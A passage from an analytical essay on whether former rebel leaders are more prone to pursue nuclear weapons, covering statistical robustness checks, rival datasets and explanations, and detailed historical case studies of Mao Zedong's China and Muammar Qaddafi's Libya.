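For the matched version, Fuhrmann and Horowitz chose five characteristics: irregular entry, recent civil war, level of democracy, number of borders and income per head. They divided each into broad bands, such as no borders, a moderate number or many, which produced 546 possible combinations. They kept only the combinations that contained both a former rebel and a leader who had not been a rebel, then reran the model on those.

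Matching prevents the model from comparing, for example, the ruler of a poor country just out of a civil war with the prime minister of a rich and peaceful one. But it can only use characteristics that researchers have measured. Irregular entry is also an awkward characteristic to match on, because for a coup leader like Park Chung-hee it was the same event as the rebellion.

Counting only the start of each programme stops long ones such as Qaddafi's from carrying extra weight. The odds ratio is still about 10, so the link does not arise merely because former rebels take longer to build a bomb. However, the fall in the number of observations suggests that only about 16 starts remain from which to estimate the effects of 13 variables, so a few different decisions could change the result considerably.

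Fuhrmann and Horowitz calculate that a new nuclear weapons programme is about 17 times as likely when a former rebel replaces a non-rebel as when one non-rebel replaces another. This estimate also rests on very few programme starts, so its direction is more believable than its size.

The link between a rebel past and the pursuit of nuclear weapons holds when the data are restricted to leaders who took office by regular means. This restriction excludes Qaddafi, Park and Zia, who all took power in coups, so coups alone do not explain the link. It also holds when Fuhrmann and Horowitz control for Colgan's revolutionary leaders or exclude them. A rebel past therefore seems to matter even when the leader does not go on to remake the country.

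The main finding held in two further checks that restricted the sample of countries. One kept only countries that had experienced a civil war or an irregular change of leader in the previous 25 years, so that stable democracies did not serve as the comparison. The other left out countries too poor to attempt a bomb, using China's income in 1955 as the cutoff.

### France, Yugoslavia and the wartime programmes

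Fourteen of the 29 former rebels who pursued nuclear weapons led France or Yugoslavia. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report similar results when they exclude these two countries. Most of the 14 held office only briefly, so excluding them removes about a fifth of the former rebels' years of pursuit, roughly as many as Qaddafi alone accounts for.

France and Yugoslavia matter much more when each leader counts as one observation, because Qaddafi then counts once and the seven French leaders count seven times. That version gives the lowest odds ratio in the table, 4.2, and its interval comes close to 1. Its margin of error does allow for similarities between leaders of the same country. Still, using one observation per leader and also leaving out both countries would be a harder test than either check alone. Only 15 former rebels and 12 other leaders would remain on the list of pursuers.

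Britain and the United States are exceptions, since neither Churchill nor Roosevelt had a rebel past. Both countries began work on the bomb during the Second World War, before the data start in 1945, when they feared that Germany would build one first. That was about as strong a reason to seek the bomb as any leader has had. The two leaders' decisions are compatible with a general tendency among former rebels to seek nuclear weapons, but they also support the realist view that leaders with very different pasts will make the same choice if the threat is great enough.

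### Disagreements about which countries sought the bomb

Governments hide nuclear weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when some of them began and whether others existed. Way and Weeks print two sets of dates, one by Singh and Way and the other by Jo and Gartzke. The table compares some of these dates with the list that Fuhrmann and Horowitz adapted from work by Philipp Bleek.

| Country | Fuhrmann and Horowitz | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke |
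|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No pursuit | 1978–90 | No pursuit |
| Egypt | No pursuit | 1965–74 | No pursuit |
| Iran | From 1989 | From 1985 | From 1974 |
| Libya | 1970–2000 | 1970–2003 | No pursuit |
| Sweden | No pursuit | No pursuit, exploration only | 1946–69 |
| Yugoslavia | 1953–62, 1982–87 | No pursuit, exploration only | 1953–63, 1982–87 |

These choices affect which leader is held responsible for a programme. If Iran's programme began in 1974, the shah started it, and if it began in 1985, it started under Khomeini. Fuhrmann and Horowitz list a different leader.

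Leaving out Argentina and Egypt makes the link between rebel experience and the pursuit of nuclear weapons harder to find. Leaving out Sweden makes it easier to find, because Tage Erlander, who had no rebel past, was prime minister for nearly all of the 24 years in which Jo and Gartzke record a Swedish programme.

Even so, Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that a rebel past remained closely linked to the pursuit of nuclear weapons when they used versions of both alternative datasets. The result with Jo and Gartzke's dates is especially useful because they include Sweden and exclude Libya, which accounts for more pursuit by a former rebel than any other country. The link also held when they counted governments that had only explored the nuclear option.

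### Personalist dictators and the bomb

Way and Weeks explain many of the same cases differently, arguing that personalist dictators have unusually strong reasons to want nuclear weapons and face little opposition at home. A dictator who fears a coup cannot safely build a strong army, because its officers might use it to seize power. A nuclear programme depends on scientists, who are less dangerous to the ruler, and a finished bomb would discourage foreign powers from trying to overthrow the regime. Nobody at home can veto the cost, so Kim Jong-il's government, for example, could spend heavily on nuclear weapons while many North Koreans were starving.

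Way and Weeks tested this on data from 1946 to 2009. Their measure of personalism is based on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether senior appointments depend on the leader's favour. It classifies Mao and Stalin as personalist dictators, but not Khrushchev.

With Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 7 percent of their years, compared with 2.1 percent for all other regimes. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent. After adjusting for borders, military capabilities and income, and leaving out very small economies, Way and Weeks estimate that personalism multiplies the odds of pursuit by about five or six, depending on the dates. The result holds when they leave out Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea, the countries that pursued the bomb longest, one at a time.

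Personalist rule has a smaller effect on starting a programme than on years of pursuit. In a given year, personalist regimes without a programme are 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start one as other regimes. These estimates rest on only 15 or 17 starts, and some are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Part of the larger difference in years of pursuit may therefore arise because personalist regimes take longer over their programmes. Way and Weeks expect such regimes to run nuclear programmes badly, for much the same reasons that their armies are weak. For former rebels, by contrast, the estimate for programme starts is at least as large as the estimate for all years of pursuit.

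Rebel experience and personalist rule overlap as explanations because Mao, Stalin, Qaddafi and Saddam were former rebels as well as personalist dictators. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz included both characteristics in one model, the odds ratio for a rebel past fell only slightly, from 8.1 to 7.2. Personalism had an odds ratio of about 2.9, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also found the link between a rebel past and the pursuit of nuclear weapons when they looked only at non-personalist regimes.

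This comparison suggests that a rebel past predicts the pursuit of nuclear weapons better than personalism does, although personalism may still matter. A former rebel who wants the bomb may need unchecked power to keep paying for it. Such power is not essential, however, since the leaders of France and Israel pursued the bomb under elected governments.

### Other parts of a leader's past

Later research has linked the pursuit of nuclear weapons to leaders' other experiences. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, examined where leaders had studied, using leader-years from 1945 to 2000. Leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But those who had studied in a Western country with nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue them, though less likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons.

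The proposed reason is that students absorb the attitudes around them. In a nuclear power, they see the status and security that the bomb brings, but they also learn that chemical and biological weapons are unacceptable. This could help explain why some leaders who had never been rebels pursued nuclear weapons, such as Bhutto, who studied in the United States and Britain, and Rajiv Gandhi, who studied in Britain.

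Indira Gandhi is a less convincing example. Matsuura and colleagues mention that she studied at Oxford, but she left before any country had a nuclear weapon, so she could not have seen there what possessing one was like. With so few leaders in the data who pursued nuclear weapons, a handful from South Asia could strongly influence the result.

The study includes a rebel past only as a control, so it is not a new test of Fuhrmann and Horowitz's claim. It also leaves out the United States, Britain and France, because studying in those countries is part of what it measures. This exclusion removes seven of the former rebels who pursued the bomb and three of the other leaders.

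Park (2023), in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, looked more directly at willingness to take risks. The study covers about 1,400 leaders between 1945 and 2000 and uses four background characteristics as indirect signs of risk tolerance: a poor childhood, military experience, international experience and a degree in a subject other than economics. Leaders with any one of these characteristics pursued nuclear weapons more often than leaders without it, and the pattern remained after adjusting for external threats and domestic politics.

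The main example is South Korea's Park Chung-hee. North Korea threatened the South before and after his presidency, and the United States withdrew troops in other periods too, yet no other South Korean president pursued the bomb. The scholar Park concludes that the security threat alone cannot explain the decision and points to the president's poor childhood, military training and impulsive personality. But Park Chung-hee had also led a coup, so the case cannot show whether his background or his rebellion mattered more. The four characteristics are also uncertain measures of risk tolerance. International experience, for instance, might change what leaders believe about nuclear weapons without making them more willing to take risks.

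Some experiences may increase support for nuclear weapons while making people more cautious about war. Kim (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Exposure to Wartime Violence*, found that South Koreans who experienced wartime violence as children were more likely to want their country to have nuclear weapons. In a separate study of national leaders, those who had lost family members, seen them injured or been displaced by war in childhood were less likely to start militarized disputes. Kim attributes both results to fear, although the nuclear finding is about ordinary citizens rather than leaders. If fear can lead people to support nuclear weapons, a former rebel's decision to seek them is not, by itself, evidence of a willingness to take risks.

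## Mao Zedong: from guerrilla war to Korea and the bomb

Mao Zedong is the best-documented case of a leader who may have learned from rebellion to trust force. *The International Ambitions of Mao and Nehru* (Kennedy 2011) argues that victory in China's civil war gave Mao lasting confidence that China could defeat stronger enemies. Kennedy calls such convictions "national efficacy beliefs". *The Debate Continues* (Rangachari 2012) explains that these are beliefs about a state's ability to carry out specific military or diplomatic tasks, even against a more powerful opponent. Jawaharlal Nehru, whose movement won independence without fighting, put more faith in moral persuasion.

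Confidence in force is different from willingness to take risks. Fuhrmann and Horowitz, drawing on Kennedy, suggest that choices which alarmed outsiders did not look risky to Mao because similar choices had worked before. If so, Mao should have sounded confident in private when he made them. A leader who simply tolerated risk would have seen the danger and gone ahead anyway. Chinese and Russian archives now contain enough of Mao's private messages to compare the two explanations.

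### Winning against the odds

In 1927 the Nationalist government quickly crushed Mao's first campaign, an uprising in Hunan, and he retreated into the mountains with about a thousand survivors. There he developed a form of guerrilla war that relied on retreating from strong forces and attacking weak ones. In 1934, after Mao had lost control of military policy to rivals, Nationalist armies drove the Communists from their main base. About 86,000 people set out on the retreat known as the Long March, and fewer than 10,000 reached the north-west with Mao a year later. When full-scale civil war resumed in 1946, the Nationalists had roughly three times as many soldiers, but the Communists won in little more than three years.

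This could make someone confident, but guerrilla war also taught caution. In 1947 Mao told his commanders to fight no battle they were not sure of winning. His methods were also not the only reason for the victory. Japan's invasion had badly weakened the Nationalists, and the Soviet occupation of Manchuria in 1945 helped the Communists establish themselves there.

### Entering the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. The historian Donggil Kim (2018) follows China's response almost day by day in *China’s Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*.

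While North Korea was winning, Mao was eager to join in. On 12 July he offered the North Koreans 320,000 troops. In August he told a Soviet visitor that if the Americans sent thirty to forty divisions, Chinese troops could help to "mince" them. Mao was showing the confidence that Kennedy describes, though he also stood to gain a lot and lose little by joining the winning side. His new government badly needed a quick victory, because rumours that it was about to fall had caused panic buying and runs on banks in China's cities.

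Stalin did not take up the idea. On 15 September UN forces landed at Incheon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the war turned against the North. Mao became much less eager. When Stalin asked for troops on 1 October, Mao drafted a telegram agreeing to send them, but most of the party leaders who met that afternoon were opposed, and he did not send it. Instead, he told Stalin that intervention could have "extremely serious consequences". He said that Chinese troops were not strong enough, and that a war with the United States would ruin China's plans for reconstruction and might drag in the Soviet Union.

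At a larger meeting on 4 October, most participants still opposed intervention. They argued that decades of war had exhausted the country, the economy was struggling, land reform was unfinished, and armed opponents of the government were still active. The army also had far worse weapons than the Americans and controlled neither the air nor the sea. According to notes on the meeting at commonprogram.science (1950), the fiercest opponents were Lin Biao and Gao Gang. Lin had commanded the army that won Manchuria, one of the decisive victories of the civil war, so his opposition suggests that winning that war was not enough to make someone confident of beating the Americans.

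Mao won over General Peng Dehuai, who had also opposed sending troops at first, and on 5 October the Politburo agreed to send them. Stalin had been pressing for this, but the decision depended on Soviet help. On 11 October Stalin told Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that Soviet aircraft could not support Chinese troops for at least two months, and the two agreed that China should stay out. Mao accepted this the next day and halted the preparations.

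The Politburo reversed the decision on 13 October. Peng argued that if Chinese troops took up positions in the north, the Americans and South Koreans would stop at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, where the peninsula is narrow. China would gain a buffer zone and six months to train with Soviet weapons, perhaps without fighting. There were grounds for this hope, since the American command had ordered its non-Korean troops to stay well short of the Chinese border, and Britain had sent reassurances through India. On this account, Mao went to war more because he expected the Americans to stop than because he was sure of beating them.

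Donggil Kim concludes that Mao wanted to gain as much as possible while losing as little as possible. But Mao was prepared for some combat. In the *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), written on 13 October, he proposed attacking South Korean troops first and was confident of handling them. On 17 October General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, lifted the limit on the American advance. Peng learned of this two days later, and Chinese troops still crossed into Korea that evening.

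Historians also disagree about how sincere Mao's refusals were. Shen Zhihua argues that Mao kept the message of 2 October vague to give himself time to persuade colleagues and get better terms from Stalin. But Stalin understood it as a refusal. The refusal of 12 October is harder to explain as bargaining, because Mao also ordered his army to stop preparing.

### Early victories and a failed offensive

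Mao's ambitions grew once the fighting went well. In *China's War for Korea*, Li describes how Chinese forces recaptured Pyongyang in December 1950 and took Seoul in January 1951. In October Mao had hoped to hold a line in the north, but he now wanted to drive the UN forces out of Korea. Peng's troops were exhausted and short of food, but Mao, Stalin and the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung all urged him to attack again.

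Most of Peng's senior commanders disagreed with the plan to strike south that spring. Mao believed that people, not weapons, decide wars, and China and North Korea had gathered almost 1.3 million troops. The offensive began on 22 April and became the largest battle in the Chinese army's history. China suffered 85,000 casualties, and the front line ended up farther north than it had been before the offensive. In July Mao accepted a strategy of negotiating while fighting.

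The spring offensive is better evidence for Kennedy's argument than the decision to enter the war, because Mao overruled doubts about supplies and firepower after a run of successes. But those successes were only a few months old, so the offensive does not show that Mao's confidence came from the civil war. He also changed his aims after the defeat, which suggests that evidence could change his belief in force.

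Li puts Chinese casualties at just over a million, including 152,000 dead, 383,000 wounded and 450,000 admitted to hospital. Mao's son died in an air raid. The war cost about $3.3 billion, and military spending took 33 to 43 percent of the government's budget each year from 1950 to 1953. Mao nevertheless considered the war a victory. It had saved North Korea, kept American forces away from China's border, brought in more Soviet aid and raised China's standing in the world.

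### Shelling the islands

The Nationalists had fled to Taiwan in 1949, but they still held several small islands just off the mainland, including Jinmen. In July 1954 the Communist leadership decided that China must take Taiwan, but did not call for immediate action. Chinese guns began shelling Jinmen on 3 September. The Soviet leaders were worried, but Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, find that the Soviets worked closely with China towards a peaceful outcome.

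China gained some smaller islands farther north, but the crisis also helped bring about a defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan in December 1954. In March 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower publicly threatened China with nuclear strikes (Kulacki, 2020, *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*). Zhou offered talks the following month. Mao had told Finland's ambassador in January that American atom bombs could not wipe out the Chinese people. This was partly bravado, because he had committed China to building its own bomb about two weeks earlier.

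Mao hesitated before the second crisis too. In his *Letter, Mao Zedong to Peng Dehuai and Huang Kecheng* (1958), written on 27 July after a sleepless night, he put off the attack on Jinmen to see how the situation developed. The shelling began on 23 August. Wu Lengxi, a member of the party's Central Committee, recalled in *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen* (1994) that Mao explained the shelling partly by events in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon the previous month. In his *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), Mao called Taiwan a "noose" around America's neck because defending it tied the Americans down.

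This time some of Mao's colleagues wanted to go further than he did. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2008) says Mao decided on the bombardment almost alone, then forbade attacks on American ships and restrained colleagues who wanted to invade Jinmen. The United States escorted Nationalist supply ships, and the blockade began to fail. According to *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis Revisited*, Mao called for a peaceful settlement about a month after the shelling started, and Chinese guns later fired only on odd-numbered days.

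Mao was willing to start a confrontation with a nuclear power, but he tried to control how far it went. His restraint reduced the danger but did not remove it. Eisenhower's government prepared to use nuclear weapons against China during these crises, so a mistake by either side could have been disastrous.

### The decision to build the bomb

Mao had dismissed the atom bomb as a "paper tiger" in 1946, but his party was soon recruiting Chinese nuclear scientists from abroad. In early 1950 Stalin invited him to watch a film of the first Soviet atomic test. Shen and Xia believe that this strengthened Mao's wish for a Chinese bomb, although Stalin had meant to show that Soviet weapons could protect China.

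When Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, visited in October 1954, Mao asked for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev, taken aback, offered only a small research reactor and advised Mao to spend the money on economic development, because Soviet weapons already protected China. On 15 January 1955, after geologists had found uranium in China, Mao told senior colleagues that the country must succeed now that it had Soviet help, but that it could also succeed alone, because with people and resources "we can create miracles". The meeting approved a weapons programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count Mao as pursuing the bomb only from 1956, so their data leave out the first year.

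Mao's remark about miracles fits Kennedy's account, but the reasons he gave for wanting the bomb had more to do with independence and status. In April 1956, according to the National Security Archive, he told the Politburo that China needed it to avoid being bullied. In 1958 he complained that other countries would not take China seriously without one. A leader who was certain that people decide wars would have had less need of a nuclear weapon. Efficacy beliefs therefore better explain why Mao thought China could build a bomb than why he wanted one.

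TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 that gave the nuclear programme priority over other construction projects. The shelling of Jinmen that summer made the bomb harder to build. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to help China with nuclear weapons and promised to deliver a teaching model of an atom bomb. But Mao did not consult Khrushchev before the shelling, and Shen and Xia argue that this led Khrushchev to see him as too belligerent to be trusted with such weapons. The Soviet Union withheld the model in June 1959 and had withdrawn all its nuclear specialists by August 1960.

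By 1961 China was suffering a famine after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, and some officials wanted to suspend the nuclear programme because of its cost. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, replied that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. The programme continued, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Would any Chinese leader have wanted the bomb?

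Mao's rebel past may have mattered less than China's position in his decision to seek the bomb. The United States had fought China in Korea and was protecting its rival government on Taiwan. President Harry Truman had said publicly in November 1950 that the United States was considering using the atom bomb. The National Security Archive treats the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 as central to Mao's decision. A leader with no rebel past would also have had good reason to want a bomb in these circumstances.

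The timing supports only part of this argument. Eisenhower's public threat came two months after the January 1955 meeting, so it cannot have prompted the decision. There is also no good evidence that an often-cited American nuclear threat over Korea in 1953 reached China's leaders. John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) is the standard history of the programme, thought China would probably have sought nuclear weapons even without the crises in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. Chansoria (2013) also suggests that the beliefs of Mao's revolutionary generation might have been enough.

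The American threat is also hard to separate from Mao himself. American hostility to Communist China predated his decision to send troops to Korea, but that decision and the shelling of Jinmen made it worse. If Mao's confidence in force helped to cause these crises, and the crises made the bomb more attractive, then his past and the American threat are parts of the same explanation.

The rival account is also that China could not rely on the Soviet Union. Stalin promised air cover in July 1950 and withheld it in October, although Soviet fighters began patrolling northern Korea on 1 November. Any Chinese leader would have learned from this not to depend on Moscow. But the Soviet Union was becoming more helpful by the time Mao approved the bomb at the meeting of January 1955. Two days later, it announced large-scale aid for peaceful nuclear research. Mao may have wanted an independent weapon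 because he distrusted Moscow, but Soviet aid helps to explain why he thought he could get one.

The newer archival work also changes the explanation for that aid. Lewis and Xue thought the Soviet Union promised full-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia found Chinese records showing that in July 1956 the Soviet government itself proposed changes that left China to run its uranium mining independently. They argue that Khrushchev helped mainly because he needed Mao's support against rivals in Moscow, first in 1954 and again in 1957. Mao's programme therefore benefited from a power struggle that had little to do with his willingness to take risks.

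China also doesn't offer a good comparison with a leader who had never rebelled. The people most likely to have replaced Mao in 1955, such as Liu Shaoqi, Zhou and Peng, had fought in the same revolution. Even Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, counts as a former rebel in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, and his government arguably sought nuclear weapons too.

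## Muammar Qaddafi: seeking the bomb for three decades and giving it up

Muammar Qaddafi was a 27-year-old army officer when he led the coup that overthrew Libya's king in September 1969. Within about a year he was trying to obtain nuclear weapons, and he kept trying until December 2003, when Libya announced that it would dismantle its programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data end in 2000, so they include his pursuit of the bomb but not his decision to give it up.

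### Trying to buy a bomb

At first Qaddafi hoped to buy a finished weapon. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British pressure on Libya, his representatives approached China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Qaddafi also discussed paying for an Egyptian programme with President Gamal Abdel Nasser, but Nasser died in 1970 and his successor, Anwar Sadat, dropped the idea. During the 1970s Pakistan accepted between $100 million and $500 million from Libya for its own programme. Libya expected full access to the work in return but seems to have received only training for some of its staff.

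Qaddafi could afford this because he had nationalised foreign oil companies' holdings and the price of oil had soared. Israel posed no direct threat to Libya, but Qaddafi wanted to offset Israel's nuclear weapons and gain standing as a leader of the Arab world. He later said that "all that was important was to build the bomb" and that nobody had considered where or against whom Libya might use it.

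Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, in the middle of this effort. The Soviet Union had made ratification a condition of supplying a research reactor. An agreement letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check Libya's nuclear material came into force in July 1980, and the reactor started up at Tajoura, near Tripoli, soon afterwards. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libyan scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium samples there between 1984 and 1990. They separated a little plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, and did not report it.

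Some of Libya's apparent concealment was legal. Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, or uranium ore concentrate, from Niger between 1978 and 1981. *They Will Laugh at Us* notes that Libya declared only a thousand tons. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) explains that this figure was the uranium content of everything that arrived after July 1980, and that Libya did not have to report the earlier shipments.

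Many suppliers turned Libya down. In 1973 the French government blocked the sale of 20 calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. American pressure later stopped deals with Argentina and a Belgian firm. The Soviet Union was more helpful, and in 1985 it took about 100 kilograms of Libyan yellowcake and returned several uranium compounds, including a small amount of the gas that enrichment plants use.

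Libya told the IAEA that its programme had aimed at weapons only from the mid-1980s. If that were true, about half of the 31 leader-years of pursuit that Fuhrmann and Horowitz attribute to Qaddafi would not count. His attempts to buy a bomb in the 1970s make their earlier start date more believable, although wanting to buy a weapon is different from having a programme that could build one.

### The Khan network

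Libya sought help from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had developed his country's uranium enrichment and then sold the technology abroad. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. A centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. Each centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades.

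Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official thought the work was beyond the country's abilities. A foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, spent about a decade trying to develop centrifuges in Libya and left in 1992 without producing a working one. Libya bought drawings and components from Khan in 1991. United Nations sanctions interrupted that deal the next year, and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai, where Iranian scientists received some of it.

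In 1995 Libya went back to Khan. Two years later it received 20 assembled early-model centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 its scientists had successfully run one. Libya then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later doubled the order. *They Will Laugh at Us* puts the price at $100 million to $200 million. Khan's network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

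The IAEA's findings give a fairly clear picture of how far Libya had got by the end of 2003:

| Step | What Libya had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake | Nothing |
| Turning yellowcake into gas | A partly assembled Japanese plant that never operated | Any equipment able to make uranium hexafluoride |
| Buying the gas ready-made | About 2 tonnes | The other 18 tonnes that Libya had wanted |
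| Enrichment | Three small, unfinished cascades and many parts for the advanced centrifuges | The rotating parts of the advanced centrifuges |
| Making a weapon | Design documents | The ability to make the components |

Even with working centrifuges, Libya could not have made a bomb from 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas. About two-thirds of the gas's weight is uranium, so 2 tonnes contain about 1,350 kilograms of uranium, including 9 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that one bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

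Some Libyan leaders thought they were much closer to a weapon. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, and reports in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq Matuq, both believed a weapon had been five years away. Braut-Hegghammer calls this clearly unrealistic. Other officials said there had not been much of a programme to give up. According to Al Majalla, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, called it a "programme in boxes" because Libya had not unpacked some of the equipment.

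### Why money was not enough

Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics* (2016) attributes Libya's failure to build a bomb to the weakness of the Libyan state, an argument summarised in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. A personalist dictator stays in power by weakening institutions that might challenge him, but a nuclear programme needs institutions that can plan work, train people and detect problems. Qaddafi dismantled most of the Libyan state during a "Cultural Revolution" in the 1970s.

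The results were sometimes absurd. Scientists often failed to turn up for work, and the government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions. Staff left equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand blocked the pipes of the Soviet reactor because nobody could filter the cooling water. The Japanese conversion plant arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions and sat in storage for about twelve years.

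Qaddafi knew nothing about nuclear science, and scientists told him only part of what was happening. Under one-man rule, nobody could stop him from spending money on the programme, but the same system made the spending nearly useless. This complicates the idea that one-man rule makes the bomb easier to pursue. Way and Weeks expected personalist regimes to run nuclear programmes badly, and Libya is an extreme example. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, a personalist regime with a much larger bureaucracy, came far closer to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

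### Chad, armed groups and the United States

Qaddafi took many other risks abroad. Libyan troops occupied the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in northern Chad, in 1973 and fought in Chad's civil wars on and off until 1987, when Chadian soldiers in pickup trucks routed them. In 1979 Qaddafi sent troops to save Idi Amin in Uganda, and the Tanzanian army defeated them too. Colgan adds that Libya supported at least thirty foreign insurgencies and that Qaddafi kept power despite significant opposition at home to his foreign interventions. Libya is one of the main cases behind Colgan's finding that oil and revolution together make aggression more likely.

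Libya's clashes with the United States became more serious in the 1980s. Libyan aircraft and missile batteries fired on American planes over the Gulf of Sirte, which Qaddafi claimed as Libyan waters. In April 1986 Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, killing three people. The United States responded ten days later with air strikes on Libya that hit one of Qaddafi's homes. The bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 killed 270 people, and American and British prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents.

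*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Qaddafi saw little danger in the nuclear programme before the 1986 air strikes. He did not think the United States would attack over it, and in 1981 the Soviet Union had promised support against foreign aggression. If so, his pursuit of the bomb in those years does not show that he was drawn to risk. His reliance on Soviet protection also does not fit the idea that former rebels refuse to trust allies with their safety.

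The air strikes showed that Libya could not rely on Soviet protection, and Qaddafi's reasons for wanting the bomb changed. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York. The later part of the programme therefore looks more like an attempt to deter attack, although Qaddafi needed a deterrent partly because of risks he had chosen to take.

### The secret talks

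Libya's retreat began with the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 to make Qaddafi hand over the two suspects. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to lift those sanctions if he did, but separate American sanctions would stay in place because of Libya's weapons programmes. Qaddafi surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks with the Americans and the British began the next month. The United States suspended the talks in 2000, fearing leaks during its presidential election, and resumed them in October 2001.

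Early in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Saif al-Islam Qaddafi told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. The meetings that followed achieved little for months. In September Qaddafi angrily told Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, that Libya had no banned weapons.

In October, American and British intelligence officers intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and took it to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge equipment and told the Libyans what they had found, but did not make the discovery public. Libya allowed technical experts to visit within two weeks but still claimed it wanted only nuclear power. In November, Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the enrichment plant. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted nuclear weapons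 and handed over the warhead designs.

American troops captured Saddam on 13 December. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him as well. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned to promise that Britain and the United States would respond well if he openly gave up the weapons. Libya announced on 19 December that it would do so. In January 2004 an American military aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya's nuclear and missile programmes.

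### Why Qaddafi agreed

George W. Bush's administration credited American threats. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came only days after Saddam's capture. *From Tripoli to Tehran* (Rashed, 2025) quotes the Libyan foreign minister's recollection of a 2001 warning from Bush, passed on by Algeria's president, that the United States would destroy Libya's weapons "and destroy everything with no discussion". The wording is secondhand, but Qaddafi was clearly worried and asked other Arab leaders to help convince Washington that Libya opposed terrorism.

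Threats alone do not explain what Qaddafi did next, because he placed his largest order with Khan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had also been exploring a deal long before the Iraq war, and Saddam's capture made him less willing to complete it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) doubted that he feared an invasion of Tripoli. Still, Libya made its most serious approach just as American forces were gathering to invade Iraq, so fear may have made him more eager for a deal he already wanted.

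*They Will Laugh at Us* puts more weight on bargaining. It argues that Qaddafi had long believed the United States would punish him whether he disarmed or not, and that a confession might even give it an excuse to attack. Libya made concessions only when he had some reason to believe otherwise, and it usually admitted only what the other side already knew. Saif al-Islam said the discreet handling of the *BBC China* had reassured his father that the Americans and British were sincere.

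Libya may instead have confessed because its opponents had caught it. William Tobey, in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), argues that intelligence persuaded the Libyans they were unlikely to succeed against opponents who seemed to know everything. Each new piece of intelligence both reassured Qaddafi and made the programme harder to hide, so the order of events does not show whether reassurance or exposure led Libya to confess. *They Will Laugh at Us* acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli understood the signals than of how Washington and London sent them.

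Qaddafi's priorities had also changed. By 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s, because sanctions had deprived the industry of investment. Unemployment was 25 percent, and part of the army had tried to overthrow Qaddafi in 1993. The Carnegie Endowment thought he had probably concluded that he needed Western contracts and markets more than weapons. Braut-Hegghammer likewise describes an influential group in the regime that wanted to end Libya's isolation. Radicals, some officers, and officials who allegedly made money from the nuclear purchases opposed this group.

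Economic trouble explains why Qaddafi wanted a deal better than it explains when he made one. The economy was already stagnant in 1995, when Libya revived the nuclear programme. Al Majalla says the main aim was to end the sanctions over Lockerbie, but the United Nations had suspended those in 1999. Only American sanctions still depended on Libya's weapons.

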